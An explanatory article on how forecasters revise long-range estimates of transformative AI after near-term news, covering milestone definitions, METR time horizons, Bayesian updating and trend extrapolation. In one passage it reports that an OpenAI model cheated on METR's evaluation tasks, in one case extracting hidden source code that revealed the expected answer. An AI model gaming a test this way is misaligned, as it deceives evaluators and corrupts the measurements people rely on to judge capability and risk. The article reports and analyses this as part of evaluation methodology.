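# How forecasters revise long-range estimates of transformative AI after near-term capability news

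## What long-range AI forecasts state and what counts as news about them

A long-range AI forecast estimates when AI will pass some milestone well beyond present systems, such as doing AI research without human researchers or outperforming professionals at nearly all desk work. People make these forecasts mostly because of what might happen once the milestone is reached. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as technology with a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether by changing what people can consume or by putting human survival at risk.

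Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until around 2040. In the meantime, forecasters get evidence about a much shorter period, such as when a new model comes out, a testing organisation publishes a score, or a company discloses how much of its research it has handed to AI. They then revise the distant date, sometimes by years at a time. How far and how quickly should they move it, and why do investors, who see the same headlines and have money at stake, respond differently from the people who publish forecasts?

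### One distribution, several headline numbers

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over every date on which the milestone might arrive and reserves some for the chance that it never does. This spread is her arrival distribution. If F(t) is her probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, then F rises over time and levels off at or below 100%. Her median date is the date at which F reaches 50%. Her chance by 2040 is F(2040), and her chance of "never" is 100% minus the level where F flattens out. A forecaster who puts more than 50% on "never" has no median date.

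The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are 80% as large, or 20%, 40% and 60%.

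| Summary of the same distribution | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance by 2039 | 20% |
| Chance by 2050 | 40% |
| Median date, supposing arrival before 2100 | 2050 |
| Median date, without that supposition | about 2057 |
| Chance of arrival after 2100, or never | 20% |

The 2057 figure is an interpolation, because 50% is 62.5% of 80%, and 62.5% is halfway between the percentages for 2050 and 2065. Medians across a panel do not multiply the way one person's probabilities do, so the table gives only a rough picture of a typical expert's view. The question also combined "after 2100" with "never". Still, a headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" is compatible with those same experts thinking it more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by then.

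Most arrival distributions also have a long tail of late dates. Eli Lifland forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that models the path to advanced AI. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 (Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). His 10% date is five years before the median, while his 90% date is more than fifty years after it. With a tail that long, the single most likely year usually falls well before the median.

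After the AI Futures Project published its new model, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared the most likely year from its old forecast with the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ from the median of the full set of simulations. The newspapers also mistook Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's. The comparable figures are Kokotajlo's medians for AGI. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, so his forecast lengthened by less than three years.

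Forecasts also come with conditions. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government-ordered pause would delay the milestone without making the forecast wrong.

### Four milestones

A forecast date means little without a definition of the event it refers to. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that can take over every human occupation. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job too, so the 69-year difference seems to come from the wording alone.

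Four milestones account for much of the forecasting that people now quote.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, estimate when the first general AI system will be devised. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction-market site Manifold, reproduces the conditions. One unified system must pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam-style questions, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a three-person committee is enough to resolve the question.

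The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses "AGI" to mean a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Most of the panel must agree that a system has met both conditions.

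The AI Futures Project defines the **Automated Coder** milestone as the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its model, the project uses a slightly more exact definition, in which AI with 5% of the company's computing power and no human programmers does the coding work as fast as human programmers would without AI.

Lifland and colleagues describe the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding ability, the AI needs what they call research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

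A company could reach the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher inside its own laboratory, and outsiders might not know for months. Both definitions also depend on a preference that no company is likely to test by firing people, so someone will have to infer the date from indirect signs. The Metaculus system could also exist in only one laboratory, but the question dates it by the public announcement. Only the institute's panel requires a product to be on sale at a tolerable price, though nobody has to have bought it. None of the four requires growth to speed up or living standards to change. Each is a stand-in for transformative AI, so a forecaster who predicts one correctly can still be wrong about what follows from it.

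Forecast dates depend on the milestone, even within one group of forecasters. Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which does not require a robot. At the end of October 2025, the site's forecasters expected the easier system in October 2027 and the full one in June 2033.

Definitions do not explain all the differences between forecasts. The AI Futures Project also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The ability this requires is close to what the panel's definition of AGI requires. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035, while the panel's conditional estimate for AGI a few months later was 2050. Most of that gap looks like real disagreement about AI.

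### What counts as news

Near-term capability news is anything that changes what forecasters expect of AI over the coming months or the next year or two. Model releases are the most obvious example. Andrews and Farboodi based their study on 30 release dates at four companies between November 2022 and December 2025, reasoning that a major release carries information about the rate of progress as well as its current state. Test results, company disclosures and scientific results also count. *AI #196*, one issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, covered two new OpenAI models, early reactions to a new Google model, OpenAI's figures on how its training had improved over time, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude.

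Such items vary considerably in reliability. Inc. Russia reported that independent technical checks of the Riemann proof had succeeded by 27 November 2026, while the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet recognised the problem as solved. Other results from the same fortnight had no independent check.

A release can also be bad news if forecasters had expected more. Andrews and Farboodi sort releases by whether the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier or later around the release date. This method is practical, but it measures the news by the forecasters' reaction, so it cannot show whether they reacted correctly. The sorting also depends on the milestone. Releases that were bad news for the general AI question still looked mildly good, on average, for other questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040.

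METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the time horizon to measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (or, for a stricter version, 80% of the time). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

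The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which lets it compare models that have few tests in common. The scale has no natural unit, so forecasters mostly watch how many points the top score rises in a year (roughly 15 in mid-2026).

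Neither directly measures progress towards any of the four milestones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

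The horizon depends even more on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on large, easily verified software tasks is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, where its author had expected about 4 times. For tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, the post estimates a horizon two to three times shorter than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap between benchmark tasks and messy real work is widening, so forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate the pace of progress. Redwood's post also reports a gap but does not find it growing quickly. How fast the gap is growing remains unsettled, and it matters a great deal to anyone who extrapolates the chart.

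*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The update's full title is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kokotajlo had worried a year earlier that measurement would get harder, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people on. As tests reach their limits, evidence from inside the companies matters more, such as METR's estimate that same month that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

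### Who revises

Open forecasting crowds produce a running median with a range around it. The median can change at any time because any member can update their forecast. Metaculus had about 1,800 forecasters on its general-AI question in late 2025.

Recruited panels answer fixed questionnaires. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, but on different subjects each time. It first asked about AI's impact by 2040 in a summer 2025 survey and asked again nine months later.

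Teams with explicit models publish simulated distributions, usually with each member's personal adjustments. The AI Futures Project has done this every few months since December 2025, and its revisions are the easiest to analyze because it explains which inputs changed.

Individual researchers give a probability or a date, and they do so irregularly. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% after the scientific results of November 2026. Readers can't tell from those figures alone how much each result contributed to the change.

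Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, which resolve fairly soon. No one yet knows how much of that skill carries over to less conventional questions.

Anyone who wants to know when investors expect transformative AI has to infer it from bond and share prices, because investors don't publish a probability distribution over arrival dates. New prices are available every trading day, but they also move with inflation, government borrowing and everything else investors care about.

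## Measuring the surprise and updating the odds

In November 2025, METR published a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. No model had scored higher, yet METR called the result on-trend. A forecaster who had expected the trend to continue had no reason to change her estimated date for automated research, because her estimate already accounted for models like this one.

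AI companies break records every few months, so almost any view of the future implies that the next big model will be the best so far. If a forecaster moves her date for transformative AI a little earlier every time a record falls, the date will keep getting earlier even when progress goes exactly as she expected. She should instead update on the surprise, meaning the gap between what she observes and what she had expected to observe.

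### Writing the expectation down first

That gap is hard to measure after the fact. Once people know a result, it tends to look either obvious or astonishing, and "I expected fast progress" is consistent with nearly any result. A dated numerical forecast is harder to reinterpret. *AI in 2025* (2025), a review of that year's progress, praises one forecaster for registering predictions, because they reminded readers what progress well above the trend would have meant in practice.

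The prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* reproduces the results of an informal poll from late 2025, in which METR staff forecast how long the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours (only twelve people answered) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (only ten answered). The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that the time horizon question would have a clear answer, because METR had few tasks longer than eight hours and might not publish a comparable figure.

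These two answers imply a rough distribution, with 32% on 16 hours or less, 39% on 16 to 32 hours and 29% on anything longer. The median is a little above 20 hours.

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The staff had thought it more likely than not that the horizon would pass 16 hours by December, so reaching that length was only mildly informative, though reaching it in May was more so. A horizon growing steadily from 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 to the poll's median at the end of 2026 would have reached 16 hours around the end of October. At face value, the result came nearly six months early. However, the poll covered only one date, so nobody knows what chance the staff would have given to 16 hours by May.

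The result left the 32-hour question open, because METR warns that its values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used then. Whoever settles the poll will have to judge whether a figure based on the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update is comparable.

By May, the poll was also out of date, because forecasters had adjusted their expectations after METR's February estimate of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR corrected to about 12 in March. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared general capability scores with METR's time horizons for 19 models and predicted about 16 hours for Mythos, a month before METR's result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 and arrived at 87 hours for Mythos. METR's result for Mythos was therefore half a year early by the poll, in line with Donahue's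 prediction, and possibly a disappointment to anyone who expected 87 hours. A forecaster who had shortened her dates in February and then compared Mythos with her December expectations would be counting February's news twice.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published a fuller forecast of the same quantity on 14 January 2026, and discussed it a month later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than the trend, she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was below even her 20th percentile, but the model had arrived in February, with ten months still to go. She concluded that AI was unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised her guess for the end of the year to over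 100 hours.

Although her near-term forecast had more than quadrupled, she kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. Other forecasters had told her that 10% looked a bit high, and she felt more comfortable with it after Opus 4.6. She thought automated research would also require judgement and creativity, which METR's software tasks mostly do not test.

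Even a written forecast can be too loosely worded to score. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but she found the case more ambiguous when she came to score it in a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

### Signal and measurement error

Measurement error accounts for part of any gap between a result and an expectation. METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. It extends well below 16 hours and well above 32, so strictly speaking it settled neither of the poll's questions. The interval covers about 2.7 doublings, or most of a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

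METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. It assumes that the chance of success, p, falls with the length of the task in this way:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. To estimate h well, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes, but the strongest models fail few of them. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

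In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. An unnecessary penalty on steep curves had made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% time horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained later that month. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A forecaster who had moved her dates earlier because of the 14.5-hour estimate now had to move them partway back, even though the model had not changed.

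The same post tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data. Most of them reduced the recent figures further.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
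| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour figure is strange because it comes from crediting the model with successes it did not have. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon. METR's researcher cautions against relying on the adjustment for task lengths, which extrapolates from deliberately noisier data to data with no noise.

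All five figures are inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. That seems right for Opus 4.6 taken alone, but it was still clearly a strong model. Cotra notes that it solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours.

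GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, brought a different problem. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) reported an estimate for each way of treating the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
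| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given |

If a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The two scoring methods measure different things, so more data would not settle which to use.

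METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was sensible because METR had to assess whether the model was dangerous. But a forecaster can't cite Sol as fresh evidence that the trend is holding, since METR used the trend to judge Sol.

### Bayes' rule and three worlds

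Bayes' rule turns a surprise into a revision. With two competing hypotheses, it is easiest to write in terms of odds:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the news is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is why a result that everyone expected should not change the forecast.

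Here is an invented example. A forecaster wants the chance that AI will automate AI research within five years, and she considers three possible worlds. In the slow world, AI development soon runs into serious obstacles. In the medium world, recent trends continue. In the fast world, AI speeds up its own development. She gives these worlds weights of 50%, 35% and 15%, and thinks the milestone has a 5%, 30% and 80% chance of arriving in time in each. Her overall forecast is

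0.50 × 5% + 0.35 × 30% + 0.15 × 80% = 25%.

Over the next year, she might hear that AI has completed a months-long research project at a leading company without human help, or that a new model has scored unusually high on a coding benchmark. She writes down beforehand how probable each piece of news would be in each world.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast | Overall chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
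| Weight before any news | 50% | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Probability of the research project | 5% | 20% | 60% | |
| Weight after the research project | 13.5% | 37.8% | 48.6% | 51% |
| Probability of the benchmark score | 15% | 20% | 30% | |
| Weight after the benchmark score | 39.5% | 36.8% | 23.7% | 32% |

To get the new weights, she multiplies each old weight by the probability of the news in that world, then divides each product by the sum of the products. For the research project, the products are 2.5%, 7% and 9%, which add up to 18.5%. The fast world's new weight is 9 divided by 18.5, or just under half. Applying the new weights to the same 5%, 30% and 80% gives 51%.

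The odds of the fast world against the slow world started at 15 to 50. The research project is twelve times as probable in the fast world, so seeing it would move the odds to 180 to 50. The benchmark score is only twice as probable in the fast world, so from the same starting odds it would move them to 30 to 50.

Before the year began, she would have given the research project an 18.5% chance and the benchmark score a 19% chance, so either would have surprised her about equally. Yet one adds 26 percentage points to her forecast and the other adds 7. How far she should move depends on how much the probability of the news differs between the worlds, not on how unlikely the news seemed overall. A result with a 2% chance in all three worlds would astonish her but leave her forecast at 25%, as long as she trusted her list of worlds.

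The calculation assumes that the news changes only the weights. If the research project were itself a large step towards the milestone, she might also raise the 30% and the 80%.

Measurement error brings the likelihoods closer together. Suppose the company itself makes the announcement, and in every world there is a one in five chance that it would announce a success even if no such project had succeeded. The probability of an announcement is then 24% in the slow world, 36% in the medium world and 68% in the fast world. Her forecast rises to 36% instead of 51%. She should treat a wide confidence interval the same way, by asking how often each world would produce the reported number, errors included, instead of treating the number as the truth.

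Forecasters who disagree about AI news often disagree about these likelihoods. If Naam is right that real work increasingly lags behind benchmarks, scores could keep climbing even in a slow world, and a high score should change forecasters' estimates only a little. Someone who thinks benchmark gains carry over to real research will assign very different likelihoods and revise their estimate much more after the same score.

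Evidence about how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies should separate the worlds better, if measured well. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview, it reported a staff survey that seemed to show about a fourfold productivity gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explained how he would revise his forecasts if he came to believe that AI assistance was as useful as having all technical employees work four times as fast at everything. His median for the Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for the point at which AI contributes more to AI research than humans do would fall from five years away to about 2.5.

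He did not make the revision. His own low-confidence guess was that the speed-up was about 1.55 times, and Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the questions. As in the invented example, a false alarm was too likely. But he had publicly committed to changing his mind substantially if better evidence confirmed the claim, which makes it harder for him to explain such evidence away later.

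### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Not seeing something can also be evidence. If the forecaster in the example hears of no autonomous research project by the end of the year, the fast world becomes less likely and her forecast falls from 25% to 19%. The drop is smaller than the rise would have been because she had mostly expected to hear nothing.

Greenblatt made this kind of revision in August 2025. At the start of that year, he had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, since AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and starting much larger training runs. That might have meant that by August AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified (a test of software repairs), and perhaps 75–80% on the cybersecurity test Cybench. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes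 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt moved his forecast later even though AI had progressed faster than its historical rate, because he had given real weight to still faster progress. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run. He suspected that much of the 2025 improvement was a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model in the spring, and he expected doublings of around 170 days over the next two years.

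| Chance that AI fully automates AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | about 50% | about 45% |

Converting his probabilities to odds shows how strong he took the evidence to be. Going from 25% to 15% moves the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. In effect, he treated what he had seen in 2025 as nearly twice as probable if automation misses the 2029 date as if it meets it. For the 2033 date, he treated it as only about 1.2 times as probable. He moved ten percentage points out of the period before 2029, five into the following four years and five to later dates or never.

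In arriving at 15%, he gave only about a 25% chance that by the start of 2028, AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month, since the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days. From there, he thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another 3 to 18 months.

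He also saw a reason to move his estimate earlier. Steady progress through 2025 made it less likely that AI had been about to level off soon after GPT-4, which supported continued growth into the 2030s. He judged this reason too weak to outweigh the missing burst of progress. But a forecaster who had expected AI to level off should have moved the date earlier in response to the same figures.

*How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models improved during 2025, and argues against drawing large conclusions about AGI dates from so few. The small sample is a good reason to distrust the difference between 135 and 185 days. It matters less for GPT-5's failure to reach 8 hours, because METR would have had to understate the model's horizon by a factor of three and a half for the true figure to be that high.

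A reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether he was giving too much weight to one model, GPT-5, since OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible instead of showing the best it could do. Greenblatt's case also rested on large expansions of reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, none of which had produced a very large jump.

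Another explanation is that the companies had botched their biggest training runs and would progress quickly once they fixed them. Redwood Research replies that by the time a company gets one scale of training to work well, it is already attempting the next. On that view, such mistakes are always part of the trend, and fixing them wouldn't produce a burst of progress above it. This seems fair for the industry as a whole, though a single company could still have an unusually bad run.

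By March 2026, Greenblatt had fully reversed the cut to his nearer estimate. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all been well above his expectations. Redwood Research gives his new estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 as perhaps 26%, slightly above his original 25%. The August cut could still have been reasonable, since none of those models existed then.

### If none of the worlds is right

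Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the scenarios a forecaster has listed. If the true scenario is missing, she may become more and more confident in whichever listed scenario is least wrong.

Greenblatt greatly underestimated how well AI would do on large, easily verified software tasks. He had not properly accounted for two benefits of easy checking. Companies can train AI more effectively on tasks with checkable results, and the AI can keep testing and repairing its own work as it goes. He would not have found this mistake by weighing fast against slow progress.

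Trend lines have the same weakness. Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures that progress had sped up, compared with a single straight line fitted to data since 2023. The best overall fit used one line for models trained to reason at length before answering and another for the rest. Several other curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

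A forecaster can protect herself somewhat by reserving weight for "none of these". Suppose she moves 10% of her weight to an unspecified world in which the milestone has a 25% chance and the research project has a 20% chance. After news of the project, her forecast is 48% instead of 51%. The small difference isn't very reassuring, because she had to make up the numbers for a world she couldn't describe.

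It is more useful to check how probable the news was overall. The research project had an 18.5% chance, so it gives her no particular reason to doubt her list of worlds. If a result had a 2% chance in every world, Bayes' rule would leave her forecast unchanged, but she should suspect that a world is missing and look for it before trusting the 25% again. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to read 51% as a precise answer. It is a weaker reason to doubt the comparison between the research project and the benchmark score, because the two revisions differ greatly and she can defend each of the likelihoods behind that difference.

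### Several results from one model

A company usually publishes dozens of test scores with each new model. Multiplying their likelihood ratios together is valid only if the scores are independent under each hypothesis being compared.

Suppose the forecaster hears of two autonomous research projects. If they were independent, she would apply the likelihoods of 5%, 20% and 60% twice, and her forecast would rise from 25% to 69%. But if the same model did both, and any model able to do one could almost certainly do the other, the second project would give her almost no new information. She should then stay close to 51%, and counting the projects separately would put her forecast about 18 points too high.

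Real test scores carry much of the same information. Donahue found that among 14 recent reasoning models, a general capability score accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in METR's time horizons. A forecaster who has already revised her dates because of a model's general score should expect to learn little from its time horizon, unless the two disagree. She would learn more from a test of a different kind of ability. METR's November 2026 tasks, for example, included scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at this, even as their results on checkable tasks kept improving.

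A practical approach is to treat each release as one observation and estimate how probable its full set of results would be under each scenario. Separate releases can be counted as more independent evidence. Redwood Research describes Greenblatt reasoning this way in early 2026. One group of models that exceeded his expectations gave him little reason to update by itself, because some models will always be larger jumps than others, but another strong model soon afterwards was harder to attribute to chance.

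Successive releases are not fully independent either, because companies adopt the same methods at around the same time. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers began using more computing power while models answer and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning. When progress on several measures speeds up together after changes like these, the gains may all have the same cause. The forecaster then has to judge whether that cause will keep producing gains, which she can't determine by adding more scores from the same period.

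## Extending a trend to a new date

With Bayes' rule, a forecaster can work out how much weight each scenario deserves, but she still needs a date for the milestone within each one. One way to get it is to take a measure that has been growing steadily, guess what level the milestone requires, and calculate when the trend gets there. For METR's time horizon, the calculation is short:

time to the milestone = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

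The logarithm is the number of times the horizon still has to double. If the best models have a horizon of one hour and the milestone requires eight hours, the horizon must double three times. At one doubling every six months, this takes a year and a half. The AI Futures Project used this rule in the steady-growth version of its 2025 model, measuring time in months of progress at the 2024 pace. It explains this in an appendix to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

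### The level, the pace and the requirement

News can change any of the three numbers on the right-hand side: the present horizon, the doubling time, or the horizon the forecaster thinks the milestone requires.

Suppose the best model in April 2026 has an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and AI can take over all of a company's coding once the horizon reaches three years of full-time work. At 2,000 working hours a year, three years is 6,000 hours, or 4,000 times the present horizon. The table shows what happens if the forecaster first shortens the doubling time and then lowers the requirement. The calculation is an illustration, not the AI Futures Project's own, but the project's forecasters have used these doubling times and requirements.

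| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to go | Months from April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three work-years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 | October 2031 |
| Three work-years | 4 months | 12.0 | 48 | April 2030 |
| One work-year | 4 months | 10.4 | 42 | October 2029 |

Shortening the doubling time by about a quarter moves the date 18 months earlier, while cutting the requirement to a third moves it only 6 months earlier. The shorter doubling time applies to every remaining doubling, so it matters more the further away the milestone is. Changing the requirement or the present horizon only adds or removes a few doublings.

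An error in the present horizon has a limited effect on the forecast date. When METR corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026, recent horizons fell by up to 20%, which added about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks at the four-month pace. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon is 20 times longer for large, easily verified software tasks, but even that would remove only 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months. Errors that distort the pace are more harmful, because a couple of inflated recent results can make the whole trend look steeper.

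Under the formula, a jump that the trend already predicted does not change the forecast date. In the middle row of the table, if the horizon doubles to 3 hours by August 2026, one fewer doubling is needed and the remaining time drops from 48 months to 44. But four months have passed, so the date is still April 2030.

If the horizon reaches 6 hours by August, the forecaster has gained one doubling that she did not expect. If she treats it as a one-off, her date moves four months earlier, to December 2029. If she decides that the horizon now doubles every two months, her date moves to April 2028. She might also compromise on a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives July 2029. Four months of data aren't enough to determine which of these is right, and the three dates span 20 months. Most disagreement over how far to move a date after a surprising model is about this choice.

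### How fast is the horizon doubling?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, for the full series of models beginning with GPT-2 in 2019. METR got the same figure from its older set of tasks.

Growth since 2024 looks faster. METR's original report noted that the horizon might have started doubling every three to five months, but METR had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. After METR's January 2026 update, the same post put the current rate at a tenfold increase per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a METR figure of roughly 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months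 respectively, both down from 5.5.

Applying each estimate to the same example, from 1.5 hours to one work-year, shows how much depends on the choice.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Months to one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all models since GPT-2 | 6.4 months | 67 |
| AI Futures Project, before April 2026 | 5.5 months | 57 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 47 |
| METR since late 2024, reported by Help Net Security | 4.2 months | 44 |
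| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 42 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, current rate | 3.6 months | 37 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trend lines, but AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. Both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, AISI's researchers expected success rates too high to calculate a reliable horizon, Help Net Security reports. Like METR's old series, AISI's therefore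 has too few tasks that the best models fail.

Other measures also support a speed-up, though estimates of its size differ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, still longer than the 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in April.

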